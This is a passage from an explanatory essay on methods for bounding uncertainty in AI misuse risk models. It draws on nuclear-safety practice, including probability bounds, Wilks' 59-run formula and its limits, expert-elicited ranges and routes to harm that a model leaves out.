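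This took 101 runs for one input. Testing every combination of seven inputs at the same resolution would take about 100 trillion runs, so for larger models an analyst needs a more efficient method or a proof that raising some of the inputs always moves the estimate in the same direction. In the misuse model, U and E can stay at their pessimistic ends, which leaves fewer inputs to search.

The joint worst case may also be extremely unlikely. A regulator who acted on it every time would cry wolf, as Clymer and colleagues fear, even though the search had no errors. *Probability bounds* take likelihood into account without requiring a complete distribution. Suppose experts will say only that they are at least 80% sure that any misuse would be of size 6 or more. The highest expected harm that fits this belief puts the other 20% at the worst size of all:

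0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.74 ≈ 0.39.

The lowest is about 0.05. The range is wide, but it is narrower than 0 to 0.74 and uses only what the experts were willing to say. Conservative Bayesian inference similarly finds the worst distribution consistent with a partly stated belief. Murray and colleagues considered methods that work with ranges of probabilities, but noted that the calculations can be demanding and chose Bayesian networks instead.

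### The 59-run rule

Nuclear engineers often use a simpler method for the IAEA's "best estimate plus uncertainty" option. They run the model 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and report the highest result.

Fifty-nine is the smallest number of independent random runs that lets the analyst be more than 95% confident that the highest result is above the 95th percentile of the model's results. Each run has a 95% chance of falling at or below that percentile, so the chance that all n runs do is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59.

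The rule, which engineers call Wilks' formula, works for any number of inputs. The analyst doesn't need to know whether raising or lowering each input makes the outcome worse, and interactions between inputs cause no difficulty because each run uses the whole model. If some inputs depend on each other, the analyst only has to sample them from their joint distribution. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation.

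The result is often well above the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) found in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* that, for a normal distribution, 59 runs give a limit of about 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, 41% higher than the true value of 1.645. An analyst who can do 93 runs can report the second-highest result with the same confidence, which reduces the overshoot.

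The result also varies between attempts. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pal and Makai, 2004) considers it a remarkable weakness that repeating the procedure may give a higher limit. If the results vary continuously, the chance that a second batch of 59 gives a higher maximum is exactly one half, since both batches are equally likely to contain the highest result. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns the 95th percentile, but nobody should call the first maximum a worst case. Analysts may also be tempted to run several batches and report the lowest maximum.

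With more than one safety limit, 59 runs are not enough. An analyst needs 93 runs to be 95% confident that the highest values of two outputs together cover 95% of cases. That is still easier than looking for one set of inputs that is worst for both outputs, which may not exist.

The most serious limitation for AI is that a percentile can leave out rare disasters, as it did for the 0.9% hazards. Suppose 1% of the possible inputs lead to a loss of 1,000 and the rest to no loss. The chance that all 59 runs miss the disaster is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, so more often than not the analyst would report a limit of zero. The analyst would need 2,995 runs to be 95% confident that the largest result exceeds the 99.9th percentile. That is easy for a simple formula, but not for a model that takes a day per run.

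### Ranges from experts and routes left out

All of these methods depend on the ranges or distributions the analyst supplies. If experts asked about the worst misuse consider only sizes from 5 to 10, even a perfect search of the detection example will find a maximum of 0.41 and miss the 0.74 at size 2. Experts could easily make this mistake, because leaving out smaller sizes seems natural when looking for a worst case.

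Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would notice bad estimates by giving a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a mistake the whole field shares. Murray and colleagues also warn that their experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average harm, not the full spread of possible outcomes, so the model probably understates the risk where a few disasters cause most of the harm.

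Varying the inputs cannot reveal a route to harm that the model leaves out. The 59-run rule would have missed the danger of stopping the reactor pumps late if the pumps had stopped at the start of every run. In the misuse case, the developer relies on experts to confirm that only one route could push the risk over the threshold. Murray and colleagues chose a small set to model from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They acknowledge that their selection favours kinds of attack that have happened before, but think entirely new kinds are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

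Covering more routes would be expensive, because one of their risk models can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. They tried using AI models in place of experts. The AI estimates closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two human groups, but this does not establish which group was right. A developer with a limited budget may do better to spend the first few days checking the direction of each input's effect, as with Q and N above, before paying for precise estimates.

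A precise-looking result can also hide how much judgement went into it. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give too much weight to numbers, especially exact ones. They describe a more informative format, in which the analyst plots a separate curve for each expert or source, showing the probability that harm exceeds each level. Widely spaced curves show that the experts disagree, which a single average would hide.

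Even experienced users of established methods can reach different results. Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues describe an international programme that tested best-estimate calculations for nuclear reactors. They consider the methods mature enough for licensing, but report that the quality of the results depends on the user's skill and experience with both the computer model and the uncertainty method. Nuclear engineers can also check their models against experiments such as LOFT. Murray and colleagues hope to test their own models by predicting the results of future studies on how much AI helps attackers.
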